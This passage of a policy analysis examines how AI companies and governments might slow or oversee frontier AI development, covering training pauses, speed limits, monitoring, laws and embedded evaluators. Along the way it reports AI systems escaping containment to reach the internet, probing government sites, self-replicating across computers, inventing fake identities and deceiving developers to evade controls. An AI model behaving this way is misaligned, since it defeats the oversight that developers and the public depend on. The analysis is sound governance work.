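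The argument for internal-only models is stronger if "internal" means isolated research. In OpenAI's system, a model in the research stage runs on isolated machines under constant monitoring, while a model in the internal-use stage can read the company's messages and work on its code. A company that decided a model was too dangerous to sell would have good reason to keep it in the research stage and little reason to assume it was ready for internal use. Staff would lose much of the model's help with everyday research, and whether the company accepts that loss is a fair test of whether it means the restriction as a safety measure.

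### Rules that work for every first arrival

The table gives a judgement of how much each kind of rule helps, depending on which capability comes first.

| Rule | Bio uplift | Cyber offence | AI research automation | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment before staff use | Some | High | High | High |
| Access limits | Some | High | High | High |
| Isolation of risky work | Low | High | High for tests, hard for daily research | High |
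| Records and monitoring | Some | High | High | High |
| Human approval | Low | Some | High | Some |
| Reports to outsiders | Some | Some | High | Some |

Assessments, access limits and monitoring help in all four cases. They could catch an employee who misuses a model or tries to copy its weights, though they have little to do with a model's knowledge of biology. Isolation is essential for hacking and replication tests but harder to apply to everyday research, because a model that can't reach the company's code can't do much work on it.

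A company that adopted all these rules when bio uplift arrived would take on many precautions before it needed them. At OpenAI, the High rating for biology came seven months before the one for cyber offence. If the company had monitored all its models' work during those months at today's 20% overhead, the monitoring would have used about as much computing power as the work itself used in six weeks. The pause in training after the July 2026 incident lasted two weeks, so early monitoring would not clearly have saved more computing time than it used. The main reason to monitor early is to prevent a worse incident.

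If dangerous biological capabilities arrive first, an easier safeguard is to give employees models with the same filters as the public, as OpenAI does with its biology and hacking filters. Once a company has built these filters for its products, using them internally takes little extra work. Employees who study biological risks would need exemptions, but there are few of them and the company can log their work.

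A developer could base the more expensive rules on a model's access rather than on a dangerous capability. Monitoring would begin when staff let a model run code, use passwords or change company systems. A company whose staff mostly ask a model questions would spend very little on monitoring. Its costs would rise as it handed more work to agents, and the monitoring would already be running if an agent turned out to be a better hacker or researcher than expected.

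## Pauses and speed limits

Monitoring and isolation let AI development continue under supervision. Pauses stop part of that development and speed limits slow it, to give people time to finish building other safeguards.

### Four ways to slow down

"Pause" can refer to several measures, which stop different kinds of work and are not equally easy to check.

| Measure | What starts it | What ends it | Who can check |
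|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back one model's release | A dangerous test result or weak filters | Better filters, or a decision to sell to vetted users only | The public can see whether the model is on sale |
| Stopping a training run | An incident, a threshold or unfinished security work | The company's own judgement that it has fixed the problem | The company, and any outsiders it lets in |
| Limiting the pace of AI research | Progress faster than an agreed rate, or the arrival of a new model | Slower progress, the end of a waiting period, or stronger safeguards | Anyone with access to the company's internal data |
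| A moratorium across companies or countries | A law or treaty | A fixed date, or an agreed standard of safety | Inspectors and intelligence agencies |

A company that holds back a release can still use the model internally. Stopping a training run has a larger effect because the stronger model is never built, but training happens on the company's own machines, and the public usually learns about the stop from the company.

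A limit on the pace of research requires a measure of progress. Reasonable analyses of Anthropic's public test scores give estimates of its pace ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. If the law set the limit at 1.5 times, the company could produce a respectable analysis showing that it had complied, and its regulator could produce one showing that it had not. A rule about conduct, such as a ban on using a new model for research in its first weeks, would be easier to check but would control the pace only roughly.

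A moratorium depends on each party being able to see what the others are doing. IFP wants the US government and industry to develop the tools for this, including a data centre whose work outsiders can verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to be able to monitor other countries' AI computing without those countries' cooperation.

### Anthropic's changed promise

Anthropic's original promise to hold back unsafe models had an exception. In the first version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version's exception was broader. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that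 all the commitments were conditional in principle, but many people thought the promise was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, replaced the promise with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular reports on risk, and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says that missing a goal would reflect poorly on it, but that the goals are not hard commitments. Some of its remaining commitments depend on competitors:

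- If a competitor has clearly more effective protections, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar.
- Anthropic will adopt the stronger protections it recommends to the industry only if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead.
- If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing its model's risk with the risk that already exists, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report.

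Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change. First, a developer that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund find the overall case persuasive. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option.

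They also give arguments against the change. A company that breaks a public promise to pause invites scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while one that publishes a report admitting high risk and then carries on will probably face less of both. An actual pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it would have hurt the company. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without adopting its new reports. And if no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for laws that bind them all.

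The change in starting point may have the largest effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong protections and could lower them if competitors did not match them, so two companies with that policy could both keep strong protections indefinitely. Under the new policy, Anthropic begins with weaker protections and strengthens them if others do. If two companies adopted it, each could wait for the other, even if both would prefer the stronger protections. The exception for a clear lead could break the deadlock, but not in a close race, where neither company has a clear lead.

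According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development once a model reached the Critical level for cyber offence, to allow time for further protections. In August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it already had a written rule to follow, and it paused training.

### The pauses of 2026

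Several pauses followed in the next few months.

| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August 18 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement |
| September 25 | OpenAI | Training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models | Until October 1 |
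| November 30 | Anthropic | The first phase of training for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, until January |
| November 30 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. It was the natural stage for OpenAI to pause, because models in this stage often run code and use tools, and can do damage if they escape their isolated environment. OpenAI said in August that before starting its largest training run, it would do smaller ones to see how the models behaved and to test its safeguards. It also used the pause to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. Fortune reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

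The September pause came after an internal research model reached the internet from a restricted environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI would resume work only after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial testing. The company abandoned the run that had produced the escape and planned a new one with more alignment work. Customers kept access to ChatGPT and the company's other public services, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报.

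OpenAI barred internet access during training when it resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had also said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

Sources disagree even on how long this pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) gives 11 days, which would mean it began on September 20, the day of the escape. But Condon places the decision to stop on September 25, which would make it six days.

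Outsiders also have trouble judging why a company has paused. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports that online commenters asked in August what evidence would show that OpenAI had finished its security work. Some suspected the pause was marketing, and another wondered whether laboratories would start to cite safety as an excuse when a training run was going badly. OpenAI was under pressure to speed up, because its quarterly revenue had grown by 18% and some investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic. That pressure makes a pause purely for show less likely, but it doesn't rule out one that hides a technical problem.

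In August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, it postponed its next training run. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay, also describes wider changes to the company's work.

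Anthropic said the delay was meant to protect the next model's weights better and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if it had not made enough progress by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building stronger models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. These moves may slow Anthropic for longer than the six-week delay, since the staff could stay in their new jobs after training starts.

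Anthropic's delay shows that a company may hold back even when no promise requires it. But Anthropic chose when the delay began, how long it lasted and what test had to be met before resuming, and it could have chosen differently without breaking any commitment. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume, but it had at least specified in its framework what would trigger the August slowdown.

### Proposals for a speed limit

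Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants states to be free to go further than the federal law in most areas.

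The speed limits are aimed at research automation, but Amodei has also asked for broader government powers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for cyber offence, biological weapons, automated research and loss of control. A government that could block a model after such tests could act on whichever of these dangers came first.

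Anthropic has begun by setting itself a small speed limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones. Staff can still use the previous model, so the company loses less than 14 days of progress. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one, it loses 14 × (1 − 1/s) days of work at the new pace. That is seven days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and a little over two if it adds 20%. The wait is more useful as a chance to test the model before staff use it to help build its successor than as a way to slow research. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

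OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. The company gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that OpenAI proposes agreed capability limits, each with its own safety check, that could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable.

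This proposal is mainly about losing control of superintelligence. Faisal quotes OpenAI's argument that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Research automation is the most likely of the four capabilities to bring such a system quickly. OpenAI had already raised the idea of slowing down for that reason, writing in *AI progress and recommendations* that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow as it approaches recursive self-improvement.

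OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Developers can use perplexity to tell which of two models is stronger on the same text, but they would still have to agree on where to stop, because it doesn't measure how far a model may safely surpass people.

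Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair description of OpenAI's current commitments, since the company has named no figure and can wait for others to agree. But having to prove that safeguards work before each step would constrain a developer if someone else judged the proof.

In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. IFP found the letter too vague to act on and proposed a conditional form of pacing. Governments would first specify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, either spreading existing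 AI more widely or making further automation safer.

Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today. IFP wants to prevent jumps like the one Claude Mythos made in hacking from coming every day or week. Moving resources also costs a company less than leaving them idle, because chips that serve customers still earn money. The plan is aimed almost entirely at research automation, and its first step, setting good thresholds, has not been done yet.

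For the period before those thresholds exist, IFP gives five criteria for policies that governments would be unlikely to regret:

1. They apply only to AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring other benefits, even if the danger from automated research turns out to be small.
4. They do not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
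5. They do not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse.

OpenAI's training pauses satisfy the second criterion, because the public kept its existing products. They fail the fourth, because only the company that paused bore the burden. A law along Amodei's lines would do better on the fourth among American companies, but not between the United States and other countries. The fifth criterion is the hardest to judge in advance. A government that can stop a dangerous model can also stop one for political reasons or by mistake. The effects can also be broad, as when the June order led to everyone losing Fable 5.

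### Full halts and deterrence

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the same organisation, asks for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that countries need a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence because nobody knows how to control it.

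These proposals are aimed at the most advanced stage of research automation, but a halt can begin before any dangerous capability arrives. It therefore depends less on the order in which capabilities arrive than any if-then commitment does, at least for models that nobody has built yet. A halt is also simpler to check than a speed limit, because inspectors would look for large training runs rather than measure progress.

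Better algorithms would weaken a halt that relied on a cap on computing power. If they kept halving the computing power a model needs about every eight months, as they did until 2023, then after two years a developer could train a model banned today with an eighth of the computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or also restrict research on algorithms, which is far harder to detect.

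Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible. IFP warns that public alarm could lead to badly designed bans, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow research but also prevent new computing power from being used on other problems.

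*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that rival states slow one another down through a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If a state feared that another was about to gain lasting dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, attack the data centre physically. Knowing this, each state would avoid the most provocative projects. A rapid cycle of AI improving AI is one of the projects that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about most.

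Deterrence requires states to see what their rivals are doing, though they don't have to trust one another. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up. A foreign spy agency with less access could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one, and a physical attack could start a war. Isolating networks to protect model weights from spies also makes sabotage by cyberattack harder, so a rival might have to choose between doing nothing and bombing a building.

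The strategy also suits only some of the orders in which dangerous capabilities could arrive. It depends on the danger coming from a large, visible project run by a state or by a company that a state protects. It would do nothing about an amateur with a downloaded model or about copies of a model spread across thousands of ordinary computers. If cyber offence came first, both states and criminals would have better tools for sabotage, and a state might not know who had damaged its training run.

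### What a pause buys against each capability

If research automation comes first, the company can stop the work that creates the danger. A pause can also make up for a late start on a safeguard. In the earlier example, capabilities A and B normally arrive 12 months apart. Suppose the developer starts the safeguard for B when A arrives. If a pause stops all progress towards B while safeguard work continues at its usual speed, the pause must last for the time the safeguard takes, minus the shortened gap between A and B.

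| Speed-up after A | Pause needed for a 9-month safeguard | Pause needed for a 24-month safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | None | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 1 month | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 20 months |

The pauses of 2026 were much shorter than most of the pauses these safeguards would need. If the speed of progress doubles, a safeguard that takes nine months to develop needs a three-month pause, and one that takes 24 months needs an 18-month pause. Anthropic's six-week pause would cover half of the first and a twelfth of the second.

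A speed limit could achieve the same result without a complete stop. The nine-month safeguard is ready on time if progress stays below about 1.3 times its normal pace. The 24-month safeguard would require limiting progress to half its normal pace, which few companies would accept voluntarily. For safeguards that take that long, starting earlier helps more than any pause a company is likely to agree to.

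These figures assume that research stops along with training. Anthropic has postponed a training run, but its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have. If they do, the January run will begin with better methods than a November run would have, and the next model will lose less than six weeks of progress. To delay dangerous capabilities by the full length of a pause, a developer has to restrict automated research too.

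If cyber offence is the first dangerous capability to arrive, delaying a model's release helps defenders only if they can use the model in the meantime. Stopping training prevents a model from attacking outside systems while its developer repairs the isolation around it. OpenAI needed that protection in 2026 because its models had escaped their isolation during research.

Delaying training may even shorten the defenders' head start. Suppose open models would match the leading developer's next model six months after its planned date, and the developer delays training it by six weeks. Defenders would have the model for only four and a half months before attackers could download an equivalent. The delay would not slow the attackers unless open developers were training on the leading model's answers and had to wait for them. If patching were the only concern, the leading developer would do better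 to train on time, with good isolation, and delay the public release.

A pause comes too late to prevent whatever help freely available models already give people trying to make biological weapons, and a few months is too short to develop new treatments. A pause could still delay the more severe level of risk, when a model can replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons. But it would have to include every developer able to build such a model, because a single published copy would defeat it. Until a pause includes all of them, a developer gets more protection from filtering its own service and withholding its model's weights.

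A pause cannot recall copies of a model that have already spread. A moratorium on large data centres might prevent those copies from training much stronger successors, but the small model that spread across four countries in an experiment didn't need a large data centre. A pause helps with replication only if it begins before a model escapes, for example when tests show that the model can carry out most of the steps needed to replicate. No leading developer has a replication threshold that would trigger a pause at that point.

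### If rivals keep going

The usual objection to a pause is that rivals use it to catch up. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and calls a six-week delay "very substantial". If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would halve it. There is also some evidence that rivals are not pausing. Constantin reports that the day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

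The objection is weaker than companies sometimes suggest. Falling behind is bad for safety only if the company that pauses is more careful than the one that overtakes it. Every company can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause, even those that think everyone should.

Amodei replies to the objection with what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's pauses and its call for shared limits show that it also accepts some delay. But Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not take pacing to mean stopping. Competition for recruits may also work better for practices that are easy to adopt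 than for a pause that could make a company lose its lead.

A binding law would deal with American competitors more reliably, and it might also avoid an antitrust problem. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow development has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. If the government imposed the same limit on everyone, companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

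A pause by American companies could let foreign competitors catch up. In October, the leading open models, which are mostly Chinese, were six to seven months behind the best American models in hacking. If all American companies stopped for six weeks while Chinese developers kept their pace, that lead would shrink to around five months. A three-month stop would leave three or four months, and an 18-month stop, which the slowest safeguards in the table would need, would put American companies almost a year behind. The lead is therefore long enough for a short pause but not a long one, unless China also slows down.

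IFP would first try to lengthen the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, better protection of model weights, and action against companies that copy American models. It would also use the existing talks with China to draw up guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them. Amodei wants a similar combination of export controls and cooperation on safety. Export controls and cooperation conflict to some degree, since China has less reason to join an agreement that preserves an American lead.

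In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Condon reports that Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

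## Public defences and outside oversight

Public defences protect people when a company's own safeguards fail, or when anyone can download the dangerous model. Most of these defences guard against a single capability, while outside oversight of AI companies can help with all four.

### Defences built for one capability

An attacker who wants to build a virus from scratch usually needs synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. To screen an order, a company compares its sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Screening in the United States has been largely voluntary, so an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't do it. Federal rules drawn up in 2024 would have made researchers with government grants buy from companies that screen, but a White House order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace them.

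Screening is better at stopping known weapons than new ones. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a model designs agents whose sequences differ from those of known weapons, so screening is unlikely to flag them. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) reports that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and wants governments to build several layers of defence before anyone demonstrates an AI-enabled weapon. Anthropic has also disclosed five cases in which people hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins, according to *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026).

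Disease surveillance works whether or not an outbreak came from a laboratory. The World Economic Forum's *At biosecurity's frontier, risks and resilience are on the rise* (2026) reports that AI is cutting the time it takes to sequence and track pathogens from weeks to hours, but that surveillance and response systems are struggling to keep pace. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, finding an outbreak 15 days sooner means finding it at an eighth of the size.

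Fast patching is the main public defence against cyberattacks, but it works only if users install the fixes. Some users are also adding new weak points. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

Cloud companies could make replication harder by checking the identity of anyone who rents a computer. An AI agent that earned money and tried to rent servers would then need a real person to answer for the account. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers, but the rule does not appear to have taken effect. It would also have missed an agent posing as an American. Newer models may get past such checks, since Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during a test. Identity checks also do nothing to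 stop a model that spreads by hacking, as the agents in the self-copying experiment did. Patching would be a better defence against that, so it helps against two of the four capabilities.

The lead times and values in this table are rough judgements.

| Defence | Slowest part | Lead time | Value if its capability comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-order screening | Laws that cover every seller | One to three years | Some, because people can misuse DNA without AI |
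| Disease surveillance | Laboratories, staff and data-sharing agreements | Several years | High, because natural outbreaks continue |
| Fast patching | Installing the fixes | Days for a browser, years for some industrial systems | High, because criminals already exploit old flaws |
| Cloud identity checks | Rules that cover providers in many countries | One to three years | Low to moderate, mainly against fraud and human hackers |

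A government that doesn't know which dangerous capability will arrive first can therefore invest in surveillance and patching with little fear of wasting the money. The case for compulsory DNA screening depends more on how likely an AI-assisted attack is.

### What forecasters think biological safeguards are worth

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to estimate that likelihood in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers surveyed the 46 experts and 22 top forecasters who, as described earlier, gave late dates for AI's virology skills. They asked for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities and under various safeguards.

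| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No added assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk, and the safeguards remove 0.85 points, or about nine-tenths of the increase. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year.

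The safeguards in the last row do not all exist. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute told the experts to assume that the leading models would have closed weights and protection against jailbreaks, and that major economies would require companies to screen synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. But developers keep publishing the weights of strong models. DNA screening would still work against someone using a downloaded model, but the 0.4% estimate is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much screening would achieve alone.

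The institute has since run a second survey, on Active Site's laboratory trial, in which novices with AI did no better at the core tasks than novices without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from 30 top forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, collected before the trial's results came out. The median respondent expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did, and virologists overestimated the most.

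After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would be 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. Few expect that result soon, and the median forecast for the AI group's success rate is 7% in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in 2030.

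The first survey's participants put the risk at 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, which OpenAI's o3 had done by April 2025. The second group was surveyed after that, yet its baseline estimate was only 0.3%, even though its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The gap may reflect the different participants, but people may also treat a test as less alarming once a model has passed it. A government that had promised to require DNA screening when AI passed the virology test would have had to act in 2025, while one waiting for proof from a laboratory trial might still be waiting in 2030.

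In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added a dashboard on which AI models forecast biological, cyber and other catastrophic risks every week. The institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says the models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. This is close to estimating how research automation would affect the other dangers, although the forecasters are themselves AI systems.

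### Three emergencies and one government

Wasil and colleagues offer an early example of testing the same safeguards against several dangers. In 2024 they worked through three imagined emergencies on paper to see how the US government would cope:

- A company uses AI to automate its research and loses control of the result.
- A foreign state steals the weights of a powerful model.
- A company publishes the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons.

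For each case, they asked how officials would find out, whether the warning would reach someone senior, and what that person could do. In the first and third cases, the company's own staff noticed the danger first. At the time, a 2023 executive order required companies to report safety test results to the government, but a worrying sign that appeared outside a formal test could go unreported. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why automated AI research mattered to national security.

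Most of the proposed remedies would help in all three emergencies. They include regular interviews with company staff, a hotline with trained operators, government auditors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency office and practice drills. In the second and third emergencies, officials could do little once the model weights were out, so Wasil and colleagues put prevention first.

The exercise left out some dangerous capabilities that could arrive first. None of its three main cases involved a wave of AI-driven attacks on power or water systems, and replication appeared only as one step in the loss-of-control scenario. The emergencies also came one at a time, but faster research could bring a second before the government had dealt with the first.

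The federal reporting duties ended in January 2025, when Donald Trump revoked the executive order. State laws have since restored some reporting, and independent evaluators have started working inside AI companies, though at the companies' invitation. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The first scenario has become less remote. In its backstory, AI has made a company's research two to three times as fast, about the speedup Cotra estimated for Anthropic's work on algorithms. The crisis begins with the next generation of models, which makes research ten times as fast.

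### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that a similar Illinois law, SB 315, starts at about the same time. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act.

SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines by the size of the harm and by whether the model gives expert-level help with a biological or similar weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois have taken a similar approach, so the middle column probably describes their laws too, though details may differ.

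| First arrival | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bio uplift | Covered | Covered |
| Cyber offence | Covered if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight | Covered, including help for human attackers |
| AI research automation | Not covered by itself | Covered as a possible cause of losing control |
| Autonomous replication | Covered if the model evades control | Covered as a possible cause of losing control |

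These laws set a much lower threshold for harm than some company policies do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law and the EU Code, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, far below the threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. The law can also cover a danger that a company has dropped from its own policy. Anthropic's policy no longer mentions cyber operations, but California still expects the company to deal with autonomous cyberattacks.

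OpenAI's legal framework also comes closer to setting a replication threshold than its Preparedness Framework does. The highest of its three tiers for loss of control includes a model that can gain resources and expand while people try to stop it. But apart from the parts on self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory and says they may change substantially.

Research automation has the weakest coverage. A company whose models suddenly improve twice as fast hasn't caused an incident, and under SB 53 it may have nothing to report until the faster research produces a model that is dangerous in some other way.

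California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from models used inside the company and to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. OpenAI interprets its duties narrowly. Its framework covers models released outside the company and "in some cases internally", for risks that arise when a model gets round oversight. The law gives such risks only as an example. The EU's rules apply to models that companies offer in Europe. Signatories of the Code must also consider risks during development, but the Code may not cover a research model that a company never plans to sell.

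The July break-in at Hugging Face shows how much depends on how reporting rules define an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, which the break-in did not. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and was not in a test designed to provoke the deception. OpenAI's agents were in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue either way. New York allows only 72 hours, but a shorter deadline doesn't help if the event falls outside the definition. The EU Code is more specific about replication and asks for a report within five days of a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights.

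Whistleblowers could report dangers that don't fit these definitions, but SB 53's protections mainly cover employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices that research has sped up might have to rely on more general employment law.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers will need one every year from 2028. The requirement takes effect more than 13 months after Anthropic announced that it had met its research automation threshold. If the company's progress stayed at twice the normal pace, its models would make over two years' worth of normal progress in that time.

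### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A pre-release test also can't show whether the company monitors all its models or responds properly to a warning, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training and question the people building it.

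Anthropic began giving a team from METR this kind of access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment, office space and use of internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable for decisions that rest on information it can't publish. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture.

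This arrangement works well when it is unclear which dangerous capability will arrive first, because evaluators already working inside the company can investigate whichever one appears, even if the company has no threshold for it. They still need the right expertise, and a team that is good at measuring research speed may know little about viruses. Anthropic's mix of evaluators partly addresses this.

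Evaluators' independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture earns money by helping customers adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic can require METR to redact some findings, as it did in the study of research speed, so the public may miss much of what the evaluators see.

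OpenAI's version gives evaluators less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the four organisations OpenAI chose, including Apollo Research and METR, but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

Both companies act voluntarily. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) had already asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow.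 Amodei now wants a law to require embedded evaluators. A law would matter most when an evaluator found a problem that was expensive to fix, because the company would then have the most reason to limit the evaluator's access.

### Can society adapt in time?

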